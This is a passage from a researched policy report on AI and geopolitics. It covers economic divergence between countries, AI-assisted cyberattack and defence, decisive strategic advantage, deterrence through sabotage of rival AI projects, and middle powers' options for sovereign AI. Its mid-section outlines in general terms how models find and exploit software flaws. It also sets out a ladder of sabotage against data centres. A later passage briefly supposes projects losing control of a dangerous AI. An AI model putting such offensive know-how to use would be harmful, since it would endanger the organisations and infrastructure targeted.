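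Losing their export industries is a bigger danger for some of these countries. The Center for Global Development finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on average since 2000. Many of the fastest-growing economies started by using cheap labour to make goods for export. Robots in rich countries could take over that work, even if wages in the exporting countries are too low for employers there to automate.

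Robots would probably threaten middle-income exporters first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a robot could work about five times as many hours as a full-time employee. A robot that cost $50,000 a year would therefore cost $10,000 for each worker it replaced. That is still five times the wage in Lilongwe, but less than factory workers earn in some middle-income countries. If robots became even cheaper, they would threaten the poorest exporters too.

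The World Bank is more hopeful. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly improve power supplies, internet connections, skills and institutions. Those conditions are hard to meet, and many governments have been trying for decades. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds that developing countries don't need to build huge models, but they do need to adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions.

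There is some precedent for skipping a stage of development. Cerutti and colleagues describe how Kenya's M-Pesa service let people send and save money by mobile phone without a bank branch nearby. An AI tutor or medical assistant could spread similarly because it needs only a phone and a connection. But an automated factory also needs steady power, expensive machines and people who can repair them.

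### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

The claim that one country could come to dominate the world economy starts from simple arithmetic. The United States produces about 26% of world output. If it grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, its output relative to everyone else's would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. It starts with 26/74, or 0.35 times as much as the others, and needs nine times as much to have 90% of the total:

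ln(9 / 0.35) / ln(1.26) ≈ 14 years.

To have 99% it needs 99 times as much, which takes about 24 years. It would pass half of world output in under five.

No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for long, but MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one might. In their example, fully automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do that and the rest make other goods, their number grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. At first, this growth would be limited to the automated part of the economy. Davidson thinks physical capital could eventually double every year, but he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

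Davidson's own argument does not assume that the leader starts out growing faster than the rest. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is the same for every country. A bigger economy grows faster and keeps increasing its share. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a constant head start on an accelerating path takes the leader's economy from 20 times the follower's to about 150 times in one unit of time.

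Trade weakens Davidson's argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If everyone had the same AI, the 74% of the world economy outside the United States could outgrow the 26% inside it. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output before the mechanism worked in its favour. Davidson thinks this is possible because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. But if they excluded everyone else, some of them might fear that a smaller group would later exclude them too.

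The spread of technology makes a much bigger difference. The following figures keep the leader growing at 30% and change only what happens elsewhere.

| Growth in the rest of the world | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 90% after 14 years, 99% after 24 |
| 15% throughout | 90% after 26 years, 99% after 46 |
| 3% for ten years, then 30% | Levels off at 78% |
| 3% for five years, then 30% | Levels off at 53% |
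| 3% for seven months, then 30% | Levels off at 29% |

If other countries stayed seven months behind the leader, as Chinese AI models have stayed behind American ones, the leader would gain only three percentage points. The delay would probably be longer, because factories take longer to copy than models. But the leader can reach 99% only if most of the world stays behind for decades.

Davidson doubts that the leader could hold everyone else back without an enormous effort. The American government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, even though those sales would make the country richer. He thinks the most likely attempt would come from the United States and its allies acting together against authoritarian countries, but one could also come from a small group that had seized power.

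A commenter on Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, on the forum LessWrong, thinks secrets will become much easier to keep. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research inside a data centre, no human employee will know enough to leak it, and even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world. This is a reasonable point about theft, but it leaves out trade. A German company that used American AI to build robots would learn from those robots, however well the Americans guarded the data centre. The commenter also assumes that nobody attacks the small country or imposes a strong trade embargo on it.

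An embargo could hurt a large country too. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds for a time, leaving the leader's share unchanged. There is no particular reason to expect equal losses, and the United States might lose more than most because it relies on foreign factories for its best chips. Davidson thinks a leader would be more likely to reduce its trade gradually, or to use the threat of ending it to get better terms.

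Materials and energy would also become a problem. At 30% a year for 24 years, the leader's output would grow more than 500-fold, and world output would be about 140 times today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. But the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining of poorer ores to make up the difference. Even if they are right about the total supply, opening mines and building power stations takes time, and much of the suitable land and ore is in other countries. If shortages stopped the boom after ten years, the leader would have 78% of world output, and the others could then start to catch up.

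Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, where almost all of the sun's energy goes. Even if a leader with 90% of world output claimed only 90% of the solar system's resources, that could make its share of output permanent. This depends on space industry being cheap and on other countries doing nothing to stop the leader.

A lead could also last without AI that improves itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations of a leader and a follower. In some, technology spread fast enough for the follower to catch up. In others, the leader used AI more widely, learned more from that use and reinvested its profits in hardware, and the gap kept growing. The follower did much better if it acted while the gap was still small. The model assumes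 that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so it shows how dominance could arise but gives little evidence of how likely that is.

### Getting richer while losing influence

In the 24-year example, the other countries double their output while their share of the world economy falls from 74% to 1%. Their people could have better medicine and cheaper goods than ever, but their governments would have almost no economic power. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this kind of dominance even if it makes nobody poorer. The fallback plan in the Forethought essay on middle powers allows this dominance, as long as the leading country leaves other countries alone and their citizens become rich.

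People who agree on the forecasts can therefore disagree about whether to be alarmed. Coefficient Giving mainly cares about living standards, so it measures the income that poor countries would gain by adopting AI sooner. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI will separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes the administration's policies as groundwork for "American AI dominance". This gives other governments reason to care about their relative position, even if their citizens are getting richer.

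A country that falls behind in relative terms can also become worse off in absolute terms. If its income doubles, it can buy more of anything that AI makes cheaper. But if another country's income has grown 500-fold, that country can outbid everyone else for copper, land and other things in limited supply, and the prices of those things may rise faster than incomes elsewhere.

Some countries could become poorer even without such bidding. In the IMF's estimates, every region gains on average, but Cerutti and colleagues also cite earlier research in which robots that replaced unskilled workers reduced output in developing countries. A country whose main export factories closed could be worse off for years, even if AI gave its schools and hospitals better tools.

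## What the gap does to the security of allies and rivals

A model that can write software can also find mistakes in it, including ones that let an outsider break in. Allies of the United States therefore need good AI to protect their own computers, but the companies that sell the best AI answer to the American government. China and Russia also worry that a large enough American lead would leave them unable to resist American demands.

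### How models find and repair flaws

To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code, looks for a likely mistake, writes an input meant to trigger it and runs the program to see whether it misbehaves. If it does, an attacker can have the model turn the mistake into a working break-in. A defender can have it write a repair, called a patch, and check that the program still works. Both start with the same steps, so a model that is good at attack is usually useful for defence too.

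Defenders have had some clear successes. AI systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software on their own in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. A month earlier, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it was patched before anyone exploited it. The British government uses frontier models to find flaws in its own systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to detect, according to an official quoted by Witts (2026) in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that frontier AI can also detect intruders and automate the response to them.

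AI models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 18 months of tests in a simulated company network. Over that period, the best public models went from making almost no progress through an attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, the agency announced another jump. Two models had solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

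### Why a weaker model leaves a defender exposed

Suppose an attacker's model can find 20 flaws in a hospital's network. If the hospital's own model finds only 12 of them, the hospital can repair those, but the attacker can still use the other eight. With an equally good model, the hospital might find all 20 first, because it can examine its own code and settings, which an attacker usually cannot see.

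An ally without the best model still gets part of the benefit. When developers repair a flaw in Windows or Linux, every user can install the patch. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in a speech that the Linux project alone patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a tax office or a power company also runs software that nobody else uses, and it must find those flaws itself. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that install patches slowly become easier to attack.

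Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research about "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and small budgets. AI strengthens their attackers, but these organisations can make little use of it for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a whole country is in the same position if price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision keeps its defenders from using models as good as its adversaries'. They conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. The NCSC similarly expects that keeping pace with frontier AI "will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come".

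The argument depends on attackers having good models, which they can get in several ways. China has its own developers, and the British defence institute RUSI notes that the Chinese security company 360 has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Other attackers use open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers, and a ban on foreign users may not prevent those sales.

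The best AI may also be too expensive to use everywhere. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while attackers need to pay for it only where they choose to attack. The report compares this with the economics of human hacking. A poor country could therefore have full legal access to the best AI and still be badly exposed.

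An ally that depends on a hosted model also risks being watched. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the work of Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of a global network can cut others off or watch what passes through it. The June 2026 order cut users off, but surveillance could matter as much to a defence ministry. If the ministry sends secret code to a company's servers for checking, the company, and perhaps its government, could learn where the ministry is weak.

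### What attackers exploit today

Most intrusions don't yet require a frontier model. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attackers mostly used software frameworks that run a model through the steps of a break-in, with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. One of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The tools search quickly and thoroughly, but they generate so much activity that they are easy to detect for now.

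Three weeks earlier, officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both statements can be right, because attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. The November report is therefore better evidence that attackers now routinely use AI than that AI has made attacks more common.

Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, still account for most successful intrusions. They call the danger from losing access "prospective rather than immediate". A ministry that has not installed last year's patches would probably improve its security more by fixing such failings than by using a better model.

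Better-protected organisations have more to gain from frontier AI, especially if their attackers are governments. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes that states were behind about 75% of them. A state can keep attacking an organisation that has closed the easy ways in, and may have a model that finds the harder ones.

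Even with equal models, defenders have a harder job. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, explains that an attack either works or doesn't, so an AI agent can try thousands of times and learn from the results. Defenders often get no such clear signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each change. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Access to frontier models therefore helps an ally only if the ally also has skilled staff and systems it can repair quickly.

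### What a decisive strategic advantage would be

The worst case for rivals is that another state gains a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants through every kind of power, and to stay in that position indefinitely. A state could be far ahead in cyberattacks or drones and still lack this advantage, because a rival with nuclear weapons could threaten unbearable retaliation.

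*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that AI could remove this obstacle. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts with AI that can do AI research. A developer with one such AI, working at 100 times human speed, could run 10,000 copies at once. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The resulting superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could also speed up weapons research.

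*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome their nuclear weapons as well. New sensors and analysis might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that a first strike could destroy them. A missile defence might then stop whatever survived. The paper notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar argument.

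### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

Sceptics think the attacker would have to succeed at too many things at once. Patell and Guest cite Sam Winter-Levy, Nikita Lalwani and a RAND essay collection for the view that a decisive advantage requires "a battery of demanding technical conditions". The attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept, but a few surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities.

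An attacker can be very likely to destroy each launcher and still be likely to miss at least one. If a state has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it destroys all 100 only 37% of the time (0.99^100). A missile defence would improve the attacker's odds of avoiding retaliation, but it must also work the first time, against an enemy that has been trying to defeat it. The calculation understates the attacker's chances if one attack could disable every launcher together, for example through a flaw in their communications. The attacker would still have to trust a method that it could not fully test in advance.

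The defender can also respond before any attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that countermeasures could defeat such plans and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A state that feared better tracking could build decoys, move its launchers more often or put more submarines to sea. But these measures take years, and an advantage that arrived within months might leave too little time. Others think spies would copy a breakthrough before it gave anyone a lasting advantage.

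Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rule out a disarming strike. They compare people who speculate about a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think that submarines will become easy to find. Detection faces real physical obstacles, and the proposed ways around them are speculative, so a disarming strike looks unlikely on present evidence, at least for the next few years.

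The argument about retaliation applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or trust an ally to use them on their behalf. Brazil and Indonesia have no nuclear weapons and no such ally, so subnuclear dominance might be decisive enough against them. A state that could switch off their power grids and banks at will could get most of what it wanted without facing a nuclear threat.

### Why fear of an advantage could cause a war

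A rival can start to worry about a decisive advantage without proof that one is possible. If it thinks it will soon be much weaker, it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 paper by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know all the facts. The rising state may promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger, nothing forces it to keep the promise.

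In a simple version of this argument, two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as control of a region. One state is declining. If it fights now, it has a chance p of winning and keeping everything for good, and war costs it c in every later year as well as this one. It values next year at δ times as much as this year. Fighting is then worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ).

If the declining state waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ. The rising state can offer it at most the whole prize this year. From next year it will offer only what the weaker state could get by fighting then, which is p − Δ − c a year. So waiting is worth at most

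1 + δ(p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ).

The first amount is larger, and the declining state fights, when

δΔ / (1 − δ) > 1 − p + c.

With an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), a cost of 0.2 a year and δ = 0.9, the left side is 9Δ and the right side is 0.7, so a drop of about eight percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war. This threshold depends heavily on some of the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Smallest drop that leads to war |
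|---|---|
| p = 0.5, c = 0.2, δ = 0.9 | 7.8 points |
| The same, but war costs 0.2 only in the first year | 5.8 points |
| The same, but war costs 0.35 a year | 9.4 points |
| The same, but δ = 0.8 | 17.5 points |
| The same, but δ = 0.95 | 3.7 points |

Patience makes war more likely here, because a patient state cares more about all the years in which it will be weak.

In the model, a mistaken fear can also lead to war. Suppose the declining state thinks that its rival may gain a decisive advantage and take everything from next year onward, and that otherwise nothing will change. With the numbers in the first row, the declining state fights if it puts the chance of this above 26%, whether or not the advantage is really possible.

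Nuclear weapons change the result. With the same p and δ, even a state that was certain to lose everything would fight only if war cost less than 0.4 a year. A full nuclear war would cost far more, but an attack that only risked one might look acceptable. If nuclear war would cost 3 a year and a strike on data centres had a 10% chance of starting it, the expected cost would be 0.3, which is below the 0.4 limit.

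The model leaves out much that matters for AI. It assumes that war settles the question for good, but a country can rebuild its data centres and may still have copies of its models. It also assumes that both sides can see the shift coming, but AI is much harder for outsiders to count than missiles, so one side may miss a real shift or imagine one that isn't happening. In the model, the two states cannot bargain over the source of the shift, whereas real states could agree to slow AI development. Patell and Guest also point out that a rival that expected to catch up in a few years would have less reason to attack.

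Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless, especially if those leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that in a crisis that started for other reasons, such as one over Taiwan, a state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might be quicker to use them.

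### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can use this fear to keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state bids for AI dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, and because every state expects this, none tries.

A rival would start with spying and then use the mildest form of sabotage that worked. An insider could tamper with training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protection is impractical, since burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build and raise the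 total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

They want governments to make this arrangement safer by explaining in advance which actions would provoke which response, and by building large data centres far from cities. They also propose inspections, so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences.

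Researchers disagree about whether the threats would work. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Patell and Guest describe a range of views on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme and Zachary Burdette and others, who think it unlikely, at the other.

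One difficulty for rivals is knowing when to act. A country that enriches uranium needs special equipment, but an AI company can use the same chips to serve customers and to improve its next model. METR estimates that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes a bid for dominance. Rivals that set a low threshold for acting would be attacking ordinary companies, but with a high threshold they might act too late.

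Quiet sabotage carries the least risk of war and works best if the victim blames a software fault, but a victim that doesn't know about the sabotage won't be deterred by it. China would also have many more targets to disable than the United States, because most of the largest AI data centres are American. The country with the better models can use them to repair the software in its own data centres, so the follower's cyberattacks may stop working as the gap grows. The follower would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. MAIM would therefore be weakest when one country is far ahead, which is the situation it is supposed to prevent.

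Nuclear deterrence requires a state only to respond to an attack, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires it to attack first, over something its rival might do later. That makes the threat less believable and any mistake more dangerous. Sabotage could still delay a project, and the possibility of it might make the leading state more willing to accept inspections.

### How the danger looks from China

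Chinese officials' statements offer little evidence of whether Beijing would act on such fears. The Communist Party's top intelligence official has expressed concerns about frontier AI similar to those of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026 the alliance warned that such AI could transform cyber operations within months. These concerns are about hacking and do not show that Beijing expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

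A 2025 study cited by Patell and Guest found that Chinese military researchers treat the achievements of American companies as part of American state power, based on what those researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. An American statement that a model belongs to a private company would therefore do little to reassure them.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but American statements could change that. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese planner who took these statements literally would have reason to prepare for a decisive American advantage, even if American engineers doubted that one was possible.

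### One leader or several

Forethought's essay on middle powers lists arguments that the world would be safer if more countries had frontier AI. If a single state were dominant and its democracy failed, no other country could limit the damage. Several middle powers have democracies that look sturdier than America's, and they could press the United States and China to slow down if development became reckless. Countries could also try different ways of governing a society full of advanced AI.

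The essay's author, who lives in Britain and admits to a bias, also gives the opposing arguments. Having more strong states means more possible wars and more pressure to cut corners, and makes it harder to control weapons that favour the attacker, above all biological ones. Even trying to alert middle powers could speed up the race by bringing in new competitors.

The number of separate projects matters if an accident at any one of them could harm everyone. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 23%. Competition might also raise each project's risk. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of more than 10% to avoid falling behind. But a leader with no competitors might become complacent, and no other country would have the expertise to notice its mistakes.

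Hendrycks and colleagues want several great powers to keep one another in check, while all of them keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Restricting access is a reasonable aim for chips, which are large purchases that governments can try to track. It is much harder for model weights, because once a developer publishes them, a criminal group can download the same file as a defence ministry.

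Hosted access avoids part of this problem. An American company can let an allied government use its model to find flaws in the country's power grid, while the company watches for misuse and closes the account if necessary. This spreads the defensive benefits without giving away the model. But an ally that can lose its account at any time would struggle to restrain the country that controls it. To be a real check on the leading country, the ally would need model weights, chips or some other source of power that the leading country could not switch off. Other states would then have one more military rival to fear.

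## What countries without frontier models can do

A country that cannot build a frontier model alone can join others to build one, or it can keep using foreign models and try to reduce the risks of relying on them. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term "sovereign AI" for strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its national interests. The term can therefore cover both a European rival to ChatGPT and a well-drafted contract with OpenAI, though the two differ greatly in cost and protect against different dangers.

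### Building a frontier model together

Days after the June order against Fable 5, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a rival to the American models would cost about $500 billion over four years, which a group of democracies would have to share.

| Item | Cost (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep voters' support, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
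| Staff | 65 |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but that comes to less than $5 billion over four years. His $3 billion for electricity would run 5.5 gigawatts of data centres for only about a year at $60 a megawatt-hour. Correcting both figures would barely change the total, because chips and buildings make up more than half of it.

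A company organised like OpenAI or Anthropic would do the research, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. The company would hire most of its 3,000 or so technical staff from American developers, partly because these hires would bring those developers' methods. Leicht expects this opportunity to shrink as the developers share less information among their own teams.

No existing programme is close to this size. In July 2026, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres, called "gigafactories". They would cost about €30 billion ($35 billion), with at most €10 billion from public funds and the rest dependent on private investors. The first should open around mid-2028. Japan's Noetra plans to use 27,500 chips, less than a hundredth of Leicht's 3 million, although Noetra's are a generation newer. South Korea's project would buy 10,000.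 These programmes also have other aims. According to Brookings, Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030, and the Korean government has several groups of companies compete for its support.

Rich democracies could afford the joint project. If the EU paid for all of it, the cost would be about 0.7% of its output in each of the four years. But Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would agree to borrow so much for a speculative project with no customers. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that every six months of delay would raise the price by at least $100 billion, because chips would be harder to buy and the American lead would be larger. At that rate, the project would cost about $600 billion by December 2026.

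The project would also need American help. Three million chips is about half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and the American government could refuse to let Nvidia sell them. The project's engineers would need AI coding agents, and the best ones are American. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop competing ones. Leicht hopes that American officials would not take the project seriously until it was too late to stop it, and that Nvidia would lobby for it because it wants more customers. The American government could still retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence.

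The EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would add researchers, money and memory chips, but Leicht expects them to prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The United States could also offer any member a better deal to leave, so he wants governments to commit most of the money at the start with no way to take it back.

Even if all this worked, the project might finish too late. Leicht thinks it could release a frontier model about two years after it began, which would be early 2029 if it began in January 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI better than the best human AI researchers in 2027. If so, the American lead could be growing fast before the coalition had a model. If Erdil is right that full automation is more likely around 2040, the coalition has enough time, but less reason to spend $500 billion immediately.

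Leicht rejects a cheaper version of the project that would stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington keeps its best models to itself, and wealth and security depend on those models, a slightly worse one would help little. If Washington keeps selling them, other countries can just buy them. His argument treats access as all or nothing, but in June foreigners lost access to two models for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's older ones. A European model a year behind the frontier could keep offices and hospitals working through a longer or wider shutdown. Leicht accepts this in another essay, where he suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback.

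In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj calls *The Moonshot* the best thing written on sovereign AI, but worries that governments could take it as a reason to do nothing. Those that cannot find $500 billion might conclude that no smaller sum is worth spending.

### Pooling only some of the work

Brookings thinks middle powers should share what needs scale, namely large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets, and keep the rest national. It calls this approach "modular sovereignty". Each country's companies would build their own products on the shared base, and could still use American services and Chinese open-weight models.

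Brookings wants the joint work to focus on AI for robots, factories and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant than in general-purpose models. China is already strong in this area, accounting for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. It recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, whose operators may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

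Japanese and European manufacturers have decades of data from their machines, but they would not want to give it to competitors. Federated training is one way to use the data without sharing it. Each firm trains a copy of the shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the project combines to improve the model.

This plan is not much cheaper than Leicht's. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. The spending would be less risky, since a better-run railway is useful even if no European model reaches the frontier. But the plan offers less protection against a model that can find flaws in a country's software, because a model trained to run factories would be poor at defending against such attacks.

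Governments could cover some of the shortfall through their ordinary purchases. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. A company with firm orders can borrow against them before it has other customers, which is how Airbus grew. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

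The EU has made only a small start on such purchasing. On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would let public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The wider package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years. That is close to the cost of Leicht's project, but the package also covers chips, cloud services and open-source software. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from.

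The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and accused the Commission of watering down stronger measures. She founded the EuroStack Industry Initiative, which campaigns for a European industrial policy for digital technology. The Parliament Magazine's *How the EU became a digital colony* notes that some supporters of EuroStack want to remove American technology, including AI models and chips, from Europe's digital supply chain altogether, while others only want European firms to be more competitive.

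Strict purchasing rules could keep the best AI out of European public services. Tech Policy Press' *How AI keeps Europe hooked on US cloud* explains that developers of closed models distribute them through the American cloud companies that supply their capital and compute. A European cloud company can run Mistral's or Alibaba's open-weight models, but not Claude, so a hospital required to use a European cloud would have to use an open-weight model. Leicht thinks this is the main danger of protecting local companies, and complains that French civil servants already lose time at the start of meetings because their domestic video-call program doesn't work.

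Caffarra's demand for tougher rules is more convincing for storage and ordinary cloud services, which European companies can already provide, than for frontier models. Europe has money and a large industrial base, but it has no frontier developer of its own to buy from and too little compute to train a frontier model. Its governments also compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead.

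In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) suggests smaller groups of countries with complementary strengths. A group that already agreed on a product could start sooner than the whole EU. Brookings similarly proposes that a few governments and industrial firms begin with Noetra's work and admit others later. No member could veto major spending, and each would get access in proportion to its contribution.

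### Trading data centres for access

American AI companies are short of compute, and some other countries have spare electricity and land. In a compute-for-access deal, a country lets an AI company or its cloud provider build data centres quickly, and the AI company guarantees the country access to its models in return. Leicht wants these contracts to promise "access parity", meaning that any model sold to American businesses would also be sold in the host country.

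Hosting data centres would cost a country far less than building a model, because the companies would probably pay for the data centres. The host would provide land, power and fast approvals. Leicht thinks an offer of one gigawatt within one to two years would be enough to interest a leading developer. One gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, close to 3% of Britain's annual consumption, so the host's consumers may notice the extra demand.

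Speed matters more to companies building data centres than tax breaks or cheap electricity, according to a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In the model, opening a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. RAND recommends that the EU create special zones where a single authority must approve suitable projects within a fixed time. It also recommends that governments pay for better security at data centres with strategic uses, partly because this would make it easier to get advanced chips.

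Leicht says that a good deal must deal with three risks.

| Risk | What could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises | The company charges more, or stops offering its best version | Several suppliers, and software that can switch between their models |
| Throttled supply | The company uses its chips for training or for other customers | Data centres in different countries under different owners, and some domestic compute |
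| A full cut-off | The company or its government ends the service | Secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a fallback model |

Competition can prevent price rises. Throttling is harder to prevent because a country cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil, and a company can always blame a chip shortage. Domestic data centres help prevent throttling only if the contract reserves some of their capacity for local customers.

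No contract can fully protect a country from a cut-off, because an American company has to obey its own government. Leicht hopes the data centres would encourage companies to lobby for the host. If Anthropic risked losing a large data centre in Australia by breaking its promise, it would have reason to ask Washington to exempt Australian customers. Australia could also threaten to cut off the data centre's electricity. Anthropic would then lose some capacity, but Australia wouldn't gain a model.

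Leicht argues that the June order did not breach parity, since Americans lost Fable 5 too. But they lost it only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. With better identity checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners.

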